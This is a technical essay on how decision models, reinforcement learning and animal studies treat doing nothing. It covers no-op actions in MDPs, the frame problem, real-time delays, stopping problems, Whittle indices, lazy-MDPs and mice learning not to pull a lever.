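In a 2002 reply to Levi, James Joyce defends assigning probabilities to one's own acts. He argues that an agent's beliefs about what she is about to do can be self-fulfilling, so she need not fit them to prior evidence as she would a weather forecast. Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), also rejects the main arguments against assigning such probabilities. Many ordinary beliefs depend on them. For example, a cook who has no idea how likely she is to make dinner can hardly say how likely her family is to eat by eight.

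The betting argument shows that bets measure these beliefs poorly, but it doesn't show that the beliefs are absent. Levi's second argument applies only when the agent is certain of her choice, and an agent who is 99% sure still has other options. But Levi and Spohn are right that using these beliefs to make decisions is dangerous in practice. The commuter who scored "don't take the train" by predicting whether she would drive or walk based her decision on a forecast of her own behaviour. A model can use the probabilities of an agent's actions to forecast events that depend on her without using them to settle what she should do.

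### Inclination as evidence

An agent's first inclination can be evidence even when its final act is an intervention. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015), describe a casino with two slot machines. A player's natural choice depends on whether the player is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking. The casino has set the payouts to exploit this habit. All four situations are equally likely:

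| Player | Lights | Natural choice | Chance that machine 1 pays | Chance that machine 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | off | machine 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | blinking | machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk | off | machine 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk | blinking | machine 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Players who follow their inclination win 15% of the time, on either machine. An inspector who assigned players to machines at random would measure a payout of 30% on both. A standard bandit program that does not record the two hidden factors would also rate the machines as equally good, and could do no better than choosing between them at random.

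But a player can notice which machine she is drawn to before she plays. If she is drawn to machine 1, the situation is in the first or last row, and machine 2 pays with probability (0.50 + 0.40)/2 = 0.45. If she is drawn to machine 2, machine 1 pays with the same probability. By always playing the other machine, she triples her winnings without learning what the casino is responding to.

The calculation conditions on the inclination and intervenes on the act. In symbols, it compares $E[Y_{x'}\mid X=x]$ for each machine $x'$, where $x$ is the machine she was inclined to play and $Y_{x'}$ is the payout if she plays $x'$. The inclination is evidence about the hidden factors because they produced it. Once she has taken it into account, she learns nothing more about the situation from her final choice, as the tickle defence claims for the kitten.

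Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that in problems like this an agent needs both observational and experimental data. The doctors' inclinations are a good guide in the manager's clinic, but in the casino, letting the players follow their habits gives the worst average, 0.15.

The method requires an inclination that still responds to the hidden factors. A player who has learned to reverse her choices may eventually feel drawn to the other machine from the start, and reversing that inclination would take her back to the machine the casino wants her to play. A program can avoid this by keeping a fixed copy of its original policy and recording what that copy would choose before deciding what to do. This works only if the policy's inputs contain some information about the hidden factors.

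## Writing a do-nothing action into a model that runs over time

A no-op is a member of the action set $\mathcal{A}$, so an MDP must define its transitions and reward in every state, as for any other action. Setting $s'=s$ and a reward of zero everywhere is correct only if the environment never changes while the agent does nothing.

A car on a flat road is heading for a stopped lorry. The state is the distance to the lorry, in car lengths, and the car's speed, in car lengths per step. In each step, the car first moves forward at its current speed, and then its speed may change. Braking lowers the speed by 1 and accelerating raises it by 1. If the driver gives no command, the car coasts, and friction lowers the speed by 1 with probability 0.2. The car hits the lorry if the distance falls to zero.

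| Distance, speed | Brake | No command | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 1 |
| 4, 1 | 3, 0 | 3, 1 (probability 0.8) or 3, 0 (0.2) | 3, 2 |
| 4, 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 2 (probability 0.8) or 2, 1 (0.2) | 2, 3 |
| 2, 2 | collision | collision | collision |

Giving no command leaves the state unchanged only in the top row, where the car has already stopped.

Suppose a collision has a reward of −100 and everything else a reward of 0. At distance 4 and speed 2, giving no command has an immediate reward of 0, but with probability 0.8 the car then reaches distance 2 at speed 2, where no command can prevent the collision. The action value of the no-op is therefore −80 without discounting, even if the driver brakes at every later step. Braking at once has a value of 0. In a model with $s'=s$, both actions would have a value of 0, because the driver could brake just as well one step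 later.

### Saying what stays the same

Early researchers in artificial intelligence struggled with the opposite task of specifying what an action does *not* change. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes defined this *frame problem* in 1969. They described a robot's world in logic, as a list of facts that can change over time. One axiom might be that a door is red after the robot paints it red. From that axiom alone, we can't infer whether the door is still open. One remedy is to add an axiom for each fact that each action leaves unchanged. With 20 actions and 100 facts, that could take nearly 2,000 axioms.

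A general rule that as little as possible changes can fail to determine what happens after a wait, even though it looks simpler. In the Yale shooting problem, which Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott devised, someone loads a gun, waits a moment and fires at Fred. The rule allows a history in which Fred dies, but it also allows one in which the gun mysteriously becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives. Each history contains a change that the other lacks, so the rule excludes neither.

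Ray Reiter's solution of 1991 uses one *successor-state axiom* for each fact $F$:

$$F_{t+1}\leftrightarrow \gamma_F^{+}(a_t,s_t)\lor\left(F_t\land\lnot\gamma_F^{-}(a_t,s_t)\right)$$

Here $\gamma_F^{+}$ covers the ways an action can make the fact true, and $\gamma_F^{-}$ the ways it can make the fact false. The gun is loaded after a step if someone loaded it during that step, or it was loaded before and nobody unloaded it. Waiting neither loads nor unloads the gun, so it stays loaded and Fred dies.

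In such a model, waiting leaves every fact unchanged unless the modeller specifies otherwise. That works for the gun but not for the moving car, whose distance from the lorry shrinks while the driver waits. The modeller has to list coasting as a cause of changes in distance.

The word "no-op" has a different meaning in Graphplan, a planning program that Avrim Blum and Merrick Furst introduced in 1995. Graphplan builds alternating layers of facts and actions. For every fact, it adds a *persistence action*, or no-op, that has that fact as its only precondition and only effect. While a robot carries a box to the next room, one persistence action carries forward the fact that the lamp is on, and another the fact that the door is open. Hundreds of them can be in the same layer as the robot's real action. By contrast, an agent that waits makes one choice for a whole step, during which many facts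 may change.

An MDP avoids the frame problem because its transition function gives the complete next state. But that function can become very large. Just 20 yes-or-no facts make 1,048,576 states, and the no-op needs an entry for each. In a model that large, people usually go back to describing each fact separately, which makes it easy to accidentally write a no-op that leaves every fact unchanged.

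### What happens to the last command

On a real machine, sending no command can mean that the machine holds the last command, releases it or hands over to another controller. The difference can decide whether the car hits the lorry:

| What the car does without a command | Next state from distance 4, speed 2 |
|---|---|
| Holds the last command, which was to brake | 2, 1 |
| Holds the last command, which was to accelerate | 2, 3 |
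| Releases the pedals and coasts | 2, 2 (probability 0.8) or 2, 1 (0.2) |
| Hands over to an automatic braking system | 2, 1 |

If the car keeps following its last command until it receives a new one, distance and speed alone don't determine what the no-op does. The state must also include the last command for the model to be Markov.

Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, cover all of these cases with a *default policy* $\beta$, which supplies an action whenever the agent has none ready. Without a command from the agent, the world then follows

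$$\mathcal{P}^{\beta}(s)(s')=\sum_{a}\beta(a\mid s)\,\mathcal{P}(s,a)(s')$$

and the expected reward is the corresponding average of $\mathcal{R}(s,a)$. The default policy may use actions that the agent itself does not have, such as braking harder than the driver can. The state has to include whatever the default policy needs in order to choose. In this framework the agent can't change $\beta$, so if the default is a bad one, all it can do is leave less to it.

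### Whether the no-op is always available

Majeed argues that a modeller can add a "no-action" action without loss of generality. He starts from a fixed set of every action that is available at some time. The modeller then decides what happens when the agent picks an action that is currently unavailable. That action may carry a large penalty, turn into an available action, or do nothing. For example, a chess player can move her feet during a game, which normally has no effect on the game.

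When the agent has no action available, the environment still moves to each possible next state with some probability. We add a no-op at these moments and give it exactly those probabilities. Because the no-op is the agent's only option then, adding it gives the agent no new choice and leaves every course of events as likely as before.

This works when the agent could not have acted anyway, but adding a no-op where the agent previously had to act can change the problem. In some chess positions, a player loses only because she must move, and a no-op that passed the turn to her opponent would save her. A faithful no-op leaves the pieces where they are, keeps it her turn and lets her clock run. So Majeed's claim holds as long as the no-op does whatever the original environment did when the agent took no action.

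Leaving out the no-op also has a drawback. A program that can only heat or cool a room has to keep switching between the two to hold a comfortable temperature, whereas a no-op would let it leave the room alone.

### How long a step lasts

A no-op lasts for one step, so its meaning depends on the length of the step. If each step of the car model lasted twice as long, a driver who gave no command would go twice as long without being able to brake.

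Very short steps also cause problems. Riemer and colleagues cite work on robots by Farrahi and Mahmood, who found that short steps make it harder to work out which action led to a later reward, while long ones make it harder to learn quick reactions. Part of the difficulty with short steps is that braking for a hundredth of a second instead of coasting hardly changes where the car ends up, so the two action values are almost equal and a learning program needs a lot of data to tell them apart.

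The discount factor has to change with the length of the time step. At $\gamma=0.99$ the effective horizon is 100 steps, which is 100 seconds if a step lasts one second but only 10 seconds if it lasts a tenth of a second. Keeping the horizon at 100 seconds with the shorter step takes a $\gamma$ of about 0.999. A modeller who shortens the steps without raising $\gamma$ may find that the agent no longer takes actions whose benefits arrive late.

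### A learned gate for doing nothing

Short steps also fill recordings of human behaviour with no-ops. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group trained programs on recordings of people in a virtual playroom, where one player gives an instruction and another carries it out. At 30 steps a second, a two-minute episode has 3,600 steps, and people take no action in most of them. The player who gives the instruction typically speaks once in about 2,000 steps. A program that never spoke would match that player at 99.95% of the steps but would fail to give any instructions.

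The group's early design separates the choice of *whether* to act from the choice of *what* to do. At every step, one part of the program picks a movement and another picks a word. Each part has a *no-op policy*, or gate, that determines whether its choice reaches the environment. The gate is a small neural network with two outputs, "act" and "don't act", and its inputs include the number of steps since the last action. If the speech gate selects "act" with probability 0.01 and the word policy gives "lift" a probability of 0.3, the program says "lift" at that step with probability 0.003. Because speech and movement have separate gates, the program can talk while standing still.

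The gate alone did not make up for the rarity of speech, and plain imitation still produced very poor language. The group weighted language errors 50 times as heavily as movement errors, spread each sentence over several steps, and added training tasks that taught the program to recognise objects.

The group also cut every run of no-ops in the recordings down to two. A ten-second pause, which is 300 steps, became two steps. This makes it easier to learn what people do, but it discards most of the information about how long they wait. A modeller who wants to know how long people wait before acting should start from the uncut recordings.

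The programs that learned by reinforcement as well as imitation also held their commands. They chose 15 actions per second and held each one for two steps, which made learning easier. The group thought this probably wasn't the best choice, and found that programs trained by imitation alone did better at 30 actions per second.

### When choosing takes time

In all of these models, the agent chooses instantly. This is harmless in a board game, where the position doesn't change while the player thinks. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, point out that researchers apply the same framework to worlds that keep changing, either by pausing the simulator while the program computes or by keeping computation time close to zero. Pausing the simulator leaves delay out of the model, so a program that computes for an hour earns the same reward as one that chooses the same action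 at once.

Ramstedt and Pal instead give the agent exactly one step to choose. While it works out the next action, the previous one is still in effect. The full state is therefore the pair $(s_t,a_t)$, and it develops as follows:

$$P(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)=\mathcal{P}(s_t,a_t)(s_{t+1})\;\pi(a_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The action in force at the start needs a fixed value, since the agent has not chosen anything yet. A no-op is the natural candidate.

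Because of the delay, the driver has to decide to brake earlier. Suppose she is coasting at distance 4 and speed 2 and decides to brake. The car still coasts through that step, then hits the lorry with probability 0.8. To be safe, she has to decide at distance 6, so that the brakes are already on when the car reaches distance 4.

Ramstedt and Pal prove that real-time interaction fits into the ordinary turn-based framework if the state includes the action chosen one step earlier. Conversely, a turn-based game fits into the real-time framework if the state records whose turn it is. Real-time interaction therefore needs no new kind of decision model, but programs still have to handle the delay. A standard learning program did worse on real-time versions of simulated robot tasks than on the turn-based versions. A new program with the one-step delay built in learned much faster than the standard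 one in real time, and on four of the six tasks it beat the standard program's turn-based results. Ramstedt and Pal suspect that a different feature of the new program's design explains that last result, so the comparison does not measure the effect of the delay alone.

A large neural network may need many steps for one choice. Riemer and colleagues study this case and split the agent's *regret*, the reward it loses compared with the best policy that could act at every step, into three parts:

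$$\Delta_{\text{realtime}}=\Delta_{\text{learn}}+\Delta_{\text{inaction}}+\Delta_{\text{delay}}$$

The learning term is the usual loss from trial and error. The inaction term is the loss from following the default policy between the agent's own actions. If a game runs at 60 frames a second and the network needs a tenth of a second per action, the default applies for 50 of every 60 frames. Riemer and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the default is always a bad choice and this loss persists however well the program learns. When the default is right, as for a car waiting at a red light, inaction causes no loss.

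More computers can remove the inaction term. Six copies of the network, started one frame apart, produce an action for every frame. But each action responds to the picture from six frames ago, so the delay term remains. How much the delay matters depends on how predictable the world is. Riemer and colleagues derive a bound that contains the factor $1-p^{k}$, where $k$ is the number of frames that pass and $p$ is the probability of the likeliest next state in the least predictable situation. For six frames, the factor is 0 in a deterministic game, about 0.06 if $p=0.99$ and about 0.47 if $p=0.9$.

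The tests used Game Boy and Atari games that ran at normal speed, with no-ops as the default. In Tetris, the pieces keep falling during a no-op. Networks that computed one action at a time played no better than chance once they had a million parameters or more, while staggered copies made far larger networks usable. On Atari, the programs beat the human score in Krull, a fairly predictable game, despite considerable delay. They struggled to stay at the human level in Boxing, where the opponent is erratic. Each copy ran on its own processor, so the results show what is possible with plenty of hardware.

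### Sets of commands that may be empty

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Process*, make doing nothing part of the form of the agent's choice. Their model divides time into short ticks. At each tick $t$ the agent sends a set $A_t$ of interventions, which may contain several commands, one or none, and the next state follows from

$$s_{t+1}\sim F(\cdot\mid s_t,A_t)$$

A car that accepts "brake", "steer left", "steer right" and "sound the horn" has $2^4=16$ possible sets of commands, including the empty set, which is the no-op. The modeller decides which sets to allow, leaving out any that make no sense, and the no-op is available only if the empty set is allowed. The modeller still has to write the no-op's transition function, $F(\cdot\mid s_t,\varnothing)$. The state $s_t$ includes everything already under way, such as a drip that is still running.

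Observations also arrive in sets, which may be empty, and they need not coincide with actions. An empty set can be informative. Suppose the probability of a fire is 1%, and a smoke detector has a 90% chance of sounding within one tick if there is a fire and never sounds otherwise. One silent tick lowers the probability of a fire to about 0.1%.

Li and colleagues tested what a program learns when thinking takes no time in its training. Each task had a deadline of 0.3, 1, 2, 4 or 8 seconds, and the program chose one of five modes of deliberation:

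| Mode | Time it takes | Average chance of success if there is time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 s | 19% |
| 2 | 0.8 s | 32% |
| 3 | 1.6 s | 47% |
| 4 | 3 s | 63% |
| 5 | 5 s | 77% |

The averages follow from the formula for success in the experiment, over tasks of every difficulty. A success earned 4 points, and a failure or a missed deadline cost 2. One program trained in a world where the clock ran during deliberation, and the other in a step-based world where deliberation was instantaneous. Both then faced the running clock:

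| | Trained with the clock running | Trained with free deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Missed deadlines | 0.0% | 79.0% |
| Successes | 46.7% | 16.1% |
| Choice of mode 5 | 21.2% | 93.6% |
| Mean return | +0.800 | −1.032 |

The set-up explains nearly all of this. Mode 5 takes longer than four of the five deadlines allow, so if the deadlines are equally common, a program that always chose it would miss 80% of them. A program that always took the slowest mode that fitted the deadline would succeed in about 47% of tasks, almost exactly the first program's rate. The second program also learned well, but for the wrong setting, one with free deliberation, where it succeeded 75.6% of the time.

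Li and colleagues trained each program only once, so their confidence intervals cover variation between test tasks but not between training runs. Another run is unlikely to reverse the result, because the gap is so large and the arithmetic behind it so simple. In a version with ten tasks in a row, time spent on early tasks used up the time for later ones. The program trained with free deliberation missed 88.9% of the deadlines in that version, compared with 3.7% for the other program.

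Letting a routine continue is also a way of doing nothing. In another experiment, a simulated guard spends 20 ticks on each checkpoint while alarms go off elsewhere, each with a deadline of 14 to 22 ticks. A program that could break off at any tick dealt with 90.9% of the alarms, while one that could decide only after finishing the current job dealt with 51.5%. The second program could not compare carrying on with breaking off, because its model contained no decision during a job.

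An automatic default can do nearly as well as a fresh decision. In a simulated kitchen, a language model tutors a student while several dishes cook. The average score was 21.288 when the model decided how to respond to each signal from the kitchen, and 21.202 when the simulation first made a standard response and then returned control to the model.

The experiments support putting time into the model, but they don't require this particular formalism. Li and colleagues concede that a POMDP with a larger state can express the same things, and they recover the ordinary POMDP as the special case with exactly one action and one observation per tick. They claim that their version makes timing visible in the interface between agent and environment, where a larger state would hide it. Someone who prefers an ordinary POMDP can expand its state to include the time left, the commands still running and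 the results yet to arrive, and let time pass while the agent computes.

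## Calculating when doing nothing is the best choice

A no-op can earn nothing now and still be the best action, because its value includes the value of the state it leads to. With $\varnothing$ for the no-op and $V^*$ for the value of a state under the best policy,

$$Q^*(s,\varnothing)=\mathcal{R}(s,\varnothing)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\mathcal{P}(s,\varnothing)(s')\,V^*(s')$$

Doing nothing is best in $s$ if no other action has a higher $Q^*$.

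### Stopping problems and inaction regions

In an *optimal stopping* problem, the agent either waits or takes one action that ends the problem. Suppose a farmer wants to sell a field that earns her nothing. One buyer a year makes an offer, which is 100 with probability 0.2 and 60 otherwise (in thousands of euros), and an offer she refuses lapses. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, the value $w$ of waiting satisfies

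$$w=0.9\left(0.2\times 100+0.8\max(60,w)\right)$$

If she refuses every low offer, then $w=18+0.72w$, so $w$ is about 64.3. This is more than 60, so she should refuse the low offers.

The average offer is 68. If every buyer offered exactly 68, waiting a year would be worth 0.9 × 68 = 61.2, and she should sell at once. Waiting is better in the first case because the offers vary and she can turn down the bad ones.

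In other problems the agent can act many times but pays a fixed cost each time. These problems have an *inaction region*, a set of states in which it is best to do nothing. Suppose a shop loses $x^2$ euros a week when its price is $x$ euros away from the ideal, and changing the price costs 40 euros. If the ideal price never moves and the weekly discount factor is 0.9, leaving the price alone costs $x^2/(1-0.9)=10x^2$ euros in total. The shop should therefore change the price only if the gap is more than 2 euros.

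When the shop does act, it should close the whole gap, because a large change costs no more than a small one. *The Economics of Inaction* (Stokey, 2009) describes how a fixed cost of acting generally makes adjustments rare but large. If the shop instead pays 20 euros for every euro of change, it should stop when the gap is down to 1 euro.

A difference between buying and selling prices also creates an inaction region. If a tractor costs 50,000 euros, resells for 30,000 and is worth 40,000 to a farm, a farmer who owns one should keep it and a farmer who doesn't should not buy one. Economists call this dependence on the past *hysteresis*. In *Hysteresis and Asset Fixity Under Uncertainty* (1991), uncertainty about farm revenue widens the inaction region because waiting has value, as it does for the farmer with the field.

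### A subsidy for resting

Now take a machine that its owner can run or rest at each step, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| State | Run | Rest |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | pays 10, becomes worn | pays 0, stays fresh |
| Worn | pays 2, stays worn | pays 0, becomes fresh with probability 0.5 |

The statistician Peter Whittle proposed a way to compare running with resting in each state. The owner receives a subsidy $\lambda$ for every step in which the machine rests, and the state's *Whittle index* is the subsidy at which running and resting are equally good. A higher index means a stronger case for running.

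For the worn state, assume that the owner runs a fresh machine. At the index she is indifferent between running and resting a worn one, so we can calculate its value as if she ran it forever:

1. A worn machine that always runs is worth $2/(1-0.9)=20$.
2. A fresh machine is worth $10+0.9\times 20=28$.
3. Resting the worn machine now is worth $\lambda+0.9\,(0.5\times 28+0.5\times 20)=\lambda+21.6$.
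4. This equals 20 when $\lambda=-1.6$.

The assumption holds, because resting a fresh machine at that subsidy is worth only −1.6 + 0.9 × 28 = 23.6.

For the fresh state, assume that the owner rests a worn machine:

1. A fresh machine that always rests is worth $\lambda/(1-0.9)=10\lambda$.
2. A worn machine that always rests collects the same subsidy at every step, so it is also worth $10\lambda$.
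3. Running the fresh machine once and resting it from then on is worth $10+0.9\times 10\lambda=10+9\lambda$.
4. This equals $10\lambda$ when $\lambda=10$.

This assumption holds too. At a subsidy of 10, resting a worn machine is worth 100 and running it is worth 2 + 90 = 92.

The negative index means that the owner should rest a worn machine even if each rest costs her up to 1.6. With no subsidy or charge, the best policy is to run the machine when it is fresh and rest it when it is worn. A fresh machine is then worth 37.9 and a worn one 31.0, compared with 28 and 20 if she always runs it. An owner who compared only the immediate payments, 2 for running a worn machine and 0 for resting it, would never rest it.

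The index differs from the loss caused by a single mistake. With no subsidy, running a worn machine once and then returning to the best policy is worth 29.9, a loss of 1.1. The charge that makes the owner indifferent between running and resting is larger, because a charge on every rest also lowers the value of running now and resting later.

### Many machines

Whittle designed the index for a *restless bandit*, in which an agent chooses $M$ of $N$ arms at each step and the arms it leaves alone may also change state. Niño-Mora (2023) explains in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* that resting arms don't change state in the classical version of the problem. For that version, with discounted rewards and one active arm at a time, Gittins and Jones proved that choosing the arm with the highest value of a similar index is optimal. When resting arms can change state, finding the best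 policy is PSPACE-hard, which is stronger evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness.

Whittle therefore relaxed the requirement that exactly $M$ arms be active at every step, requiring only that $M$ be active on average. The subsidy, which the agent forgoes for each arm it activates, is the Lagrange multiplier for this constraint. Once the subsidy is fixed, each arm becomes a separate problem like the one above. To meet the original requirement, the agent activates the $M$ arms with the highest indices at each step.

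This rule is generally not optimal. Whittle conjectured that its average reward per arm approaches the best possible as the numbers of arms and active arms grow in proportion. Richard Weber and Gideon Weiss later proved this under an extra condition and showed that the conjecture can fail without that condition. *Indexability of Restless Bandit Problems and Optimality of Whittle's Index* (2008) reports that, in simulations of a radio choosing among channels, the index rule performed near-optimally and a rule that maximises the immediate reward performed significantly worse.

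Suppose a worker has two of the machines above and must run exactly one at each step. If one is fresh and the other worn, the worker should run the fresh one. If both are worn, the worker has to run a machine with a negative index, and the pair is worth 56.0. If the worker may leave both idle, the pair is worth 58.5. The modeller can allow idling by adding a dummy machine that always pays 0. Its index is 0, so it ranks above a worn machine.

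### When there is no single index

For the machine, the set of states in which resting is best grows with the subsidy. The set is empty below −1.6, contains only the worn state between −1.6 and 10, and contains both states above 10. The machine is therefore an *indexable* arm, meaning that no state leaves the set as the subsidy rises.

The property can fail, for example with a new machine whose first step determines its future. If the machine runs in that step, it yields 50 and breaks, and from then on it yields 0 whether it runs or rests. If it rests in that step, it settles in and yields 10 at every later step in which it runs.

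| Subsidy | Value of resting first | Value of running first | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 + 90 = 90 | 50 + 0 = 50 | rest |
| 8 | 8 + 90 = 98 | 50 + 72 = 122 | run |
| 60 | 60 + 540 = 600 | 50 + 540 = 590 | rest |

At a subsidy of 8, the owner would rather have the broken machine than the settled one, because she would collect the subsidy at every later step. She would collect none with the settled machine, because running it is worth more than resting it. Raising the subsidy for resting has therefore made her run the new machine, so no single number can measure how attractive it is to rest that machine.

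Proving that an arm is indexable is often hard. In the usual method, as Niño-Mora describes it, the researcher first shows that for every subsidy the best policy has a simple form, such as resting below some threshold. The researcher then works out how the threshold depends on the subsidy and checks that it moves in only one direction as the subsidy rises. Many researchers have assumed the first step without proving it. *Conditions for indexability of restless bandits and an O(K^3) algorithm* (2020) instead uses optimal stopping, and describes the states in which resting is best by comparing plans of the form "rest until some moment, then run". Even when an arm is indexable, a formula for the index is generally difficult to obtain, as *Whittle Index Policy for Three State Collapsing Bandits* (2026) notes for arms with only three hidden states.

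### Arms that do nothing

The dummy machine has a counterpart in *bandits with knapsacks*, problems in which pulling an arm can use up limited resources. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) includes a *null arm*, which earns nothing and uses no resource except time. In a pricing problem, the null arm is a price so high that nobody buys.

Suppose a seller has 100 units for 1,000 customers, so she can sell an average of 0.1 units per customer. If every price she can set sells to at least half of the customers, no mixture of prices stays within that limit. She can stay within it by using the null arm, which makes no offer, for some customers. For example, if half of the customers would accept a price, she can offer it to one customer in five and use the null arm for the rest.

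In this basic version, the null arm mainly makes the analysis easier. The seller could instead make a real offer to everyone until the stock ran out and expect the same revenue. *Bandits with Knapsacks beyond the Worst-Case* (2020) describes how to remove the null arm from a learning program by repeating the selection step until the program picks a different arm. This loses no information, since the outcome of the null arm is already certain.

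Doing nothing matters more if resources can recover. *Non-monotonic Resource Utilization in the Bandits with Knapsacks Problem* (2022) uses the null arm to represent staying idle until new supplies arrive, and assumes that the expected supply of every resource rises while the agent waits. Doing nothing also matters if resource use must stay within an allowance at every moment. In *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* (2025), each skipped round adds to the unused allowance, so the agent can later choose an arm that uses more resources.

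### Paying to depart from a default

Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy-MDPs*, put the price on acting instead. They add a *lazy action* to an ordinary MDP, which hands the choice at that step to a default policy $\bar\pi$. Every other action costs a fixed amount $\eta$. The agent should take control only if the *lazy gap* is larger than the cost:

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\bar\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right]>\eta$$

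The gap is the difference between the value of the best action and the average value of the default policy's actions at this step. The $Q$ values in the optimal rule already include the cost of taking control later. Jacq and colleagues prove that the agent never takes control if $\eta$ exceeds the largest gap calculated for the default policy alone.

If the default for the same machine is "always run", resting it for one step when it is worn and then returning to the default is worth 21.6, compared with 20 for running it. The largest gap is therefore 1.6, and the owner should rest the worn machine if overriding the default costs less than that. This is the Whittle index with its sign reversed, because paying a fee to rest is the same as receiving a negative subsidy. Resting can therefore be the costly intervention, with running as the lazy choice.

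In one experiment by Jacq and colleagues, a program crosses rivers on slippery bridges. The default policy is optimal on land and random on the bridges, and the program learns to take control only on the bridges. In another experiment, the program can collect a small reward nearby or look for a key that leads to a larger one. With no penalty for taking control, it collects the small reward. With a penalty of 0.03, it finds the larger one, because leaving more steps to a random default policy keeps it exploring. With a penalty of 0.05, it never takes control.

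In Atari games, lazy programs often scored close to a standard learning program while controlling few of the steps. In Gravitar, they reached almost the same score while controlling less than 10% of the steps. These scores are averages of three training runs per setting. The default in these games was to press buttons at random rather than stay still, so the results only identify moments when random play is good enough.

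### Programs that learn when to act

In *Let it Cook*, Watson, Krishna and colleagues (2026) describe a program that maximises its task reward first, then breaks ties by choosing the policy that requires the fewest decisions. This avoids having to set a penalty for each decision. When the program waits, it commits to a fixed number of steps without observing its surroundings in the meantime.

In a simulated kitchen where soup takes 18 steps to cook, the program waited twice, for 5 steps each time, and used part of the remaining cooking time to fetch a dish. It finished in 33 steps, whereas waiting once for 15 steps would have taken at least 37 in total. In Pong and in a task of balancing a pole on a cart, a program that added waiting to an already trained one kept a perfect score while waiting well over half of the time. The method needs a full view of the state, because a program that can't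 tell how long the soup has been cooking can't learn from its current view alone how long to wait.

In *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, Mguni, Yang and colleagues (2025) compare inaction directly with actions that have an immediate effect and actions whose effect lasts. One part of their program chooses among the three, and other parts set the size of the action. Inaction has zero cost and is always available. The state includes any remaining effects of earlier actions.

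In a test on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, the program used fast insulin as the immediate action and slow insulin as the lasting one. Blood sugar was in the target range 90.9% of the time, compared with 64.7% for a program that had the same information but chose both doses together. Blood sugar never fell too low with either program. The test used one virtual patient, one pattern of meals and five training runs, so it is not evidence of clinical benefit.

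Two papers from October 2026 address when a language model should do nothing. *DICE* (2026) describes a tutoring system that intervenes only if the model gives its best teaching move a sufficiently higher probability than letting the student continue. A margin of 0.7 in natural logarithms would require the move to be about twice as probable. The margin makes the tutor less likely to interrupt, but it is a threshold on probabilities, so it does not directly measure how much an interruption harms the student.

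In *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), a controller can step in while a language model works on a task with software tools. Without a rule for when to stop intervening, the controller intervened at a rate of 93%, and the overall score fell by 0.071 compared with leaving the model alone. With the rule, the rate was 23% and the score rose by 0.034. Across nine decision rules, those that intervened more often tended to perform worse (correlation −0.77). The paper does not claim that frequency alone explains the difference. It also compared the controller with a fixed schedule that intervened at a similar rate, but the results did not settle whether the learned choices added anything.

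### Mice that learn not to pull

Animals may also assign a value to inaction. In *Non-action Learning*, Tanimoto, Kondo and colleagues (2020) trained thirsty mice to pull a lever for water after either of two tones. They then lowered the chance of a reward. For 13 mice, a pull brought water 70% of the time after tone A and 30% after tone B. For another 8, the chances were 30% after tone A and 10% after tone B. A mouse that did not pull got no water and no punishment.

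By the end, the mice pulled in over 80% of trials with tone A and under 25% of trials with tone B. The 30% tone therefore had opposite effects in the two groups. Skipping tone B did not get the mice more water by saving time, since they earned about the same number of rewards per minute in the first and last sessions.

The researchers fitted several learning models to the choices. In all of them, the mouse learns a value for each option, and the basic rule for choosing is

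$$P(\text{pull})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(Q_{\text{pull}}-Q_{\text{no pull}})}}$$

The simplest model gives not pulling a fixed value of 0. Pulling can only bring water or nothing, so its value never falls below 0 and the model never predicts a pull rate under 50%. Three other models can:

- In the *cost* model, each pull has a fixed cost.
- In the *relative* model, the mouse compares the reward with what it expects from the task as a whole, including the other tone.
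- In the *saving* model, each decision not to pull earns a *covert reward* $\psi$, which could be saved effort or avoided disappointment.

Tanimoto and colleagues also tried versions with forgetting, in which the value of the option not chosen fades towards 0. Forgetting made the cost model worse, because once a mouse stopped pulling, the negative value of pulling faded back to 0, and in about half of the mice the predicted pull rate rose towards 50%. In the saving model, forgetting strengthens the habit of not pulling, because the value of not pulling approaches $\psi$ while the value of pulling fades.

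Saving models with forgetting fitted best in 20 of the 21 mice by one standard criterion and in all 21 by another. Some of these best-fitting models also included a tendency to repeat the last choice. But when the researchers simulated new choices, only the version without that tendency reproduced the high pull rate after tone A.

The covert reward works like Whittle's subsidy, except that the researchers inferred it from behaviour. They did not vary the lever's weight to test whether the inferred reward rises with the effort saved. The evidence for a reward rather than a cost also depends heavily on the forgetting rule. If nothing fades, a cost of pulling and an equal reward for not pulling have the same long-run effect, because only the difference between the two values affects the choice. If values faded towards a number other than 0, the cost model might do better.

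The saving model also works only if water is worth more than twice as much to the second group as to the first. Tanimoto and colleagues suggest that scarcer water seems more valuable, but this does not follow from the model. The analysis covers only mice whose pull rate after tone B had fallen below 25% within 20 sessions, so it can't show how common the behaviour is.

### Two errors in pricing inaction

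Suppose a roof leaks. Repairing it costs 10, and every week of leaking causes 2 worth of damage. With a weekly discount factor of 0.9, never repairing it leads to 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 in discounted damage, so the owner should repair it now. If the modeller gives the no-op a reward of 0 because "nothing happens", waiting forever appears to cost nothing and the agent never repairs the roof. More training won't help, because waiting is optimal under that incorrect reward.

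Too large a penalty for acting has the same effect, which is why the lazy program with a penalty of 0.05 never took control. Watson and colleagues likewise point out that if a program adds a reward for waiting to its task reward, a large enough weight on waiting always makes it optimal to wait as much as possible.

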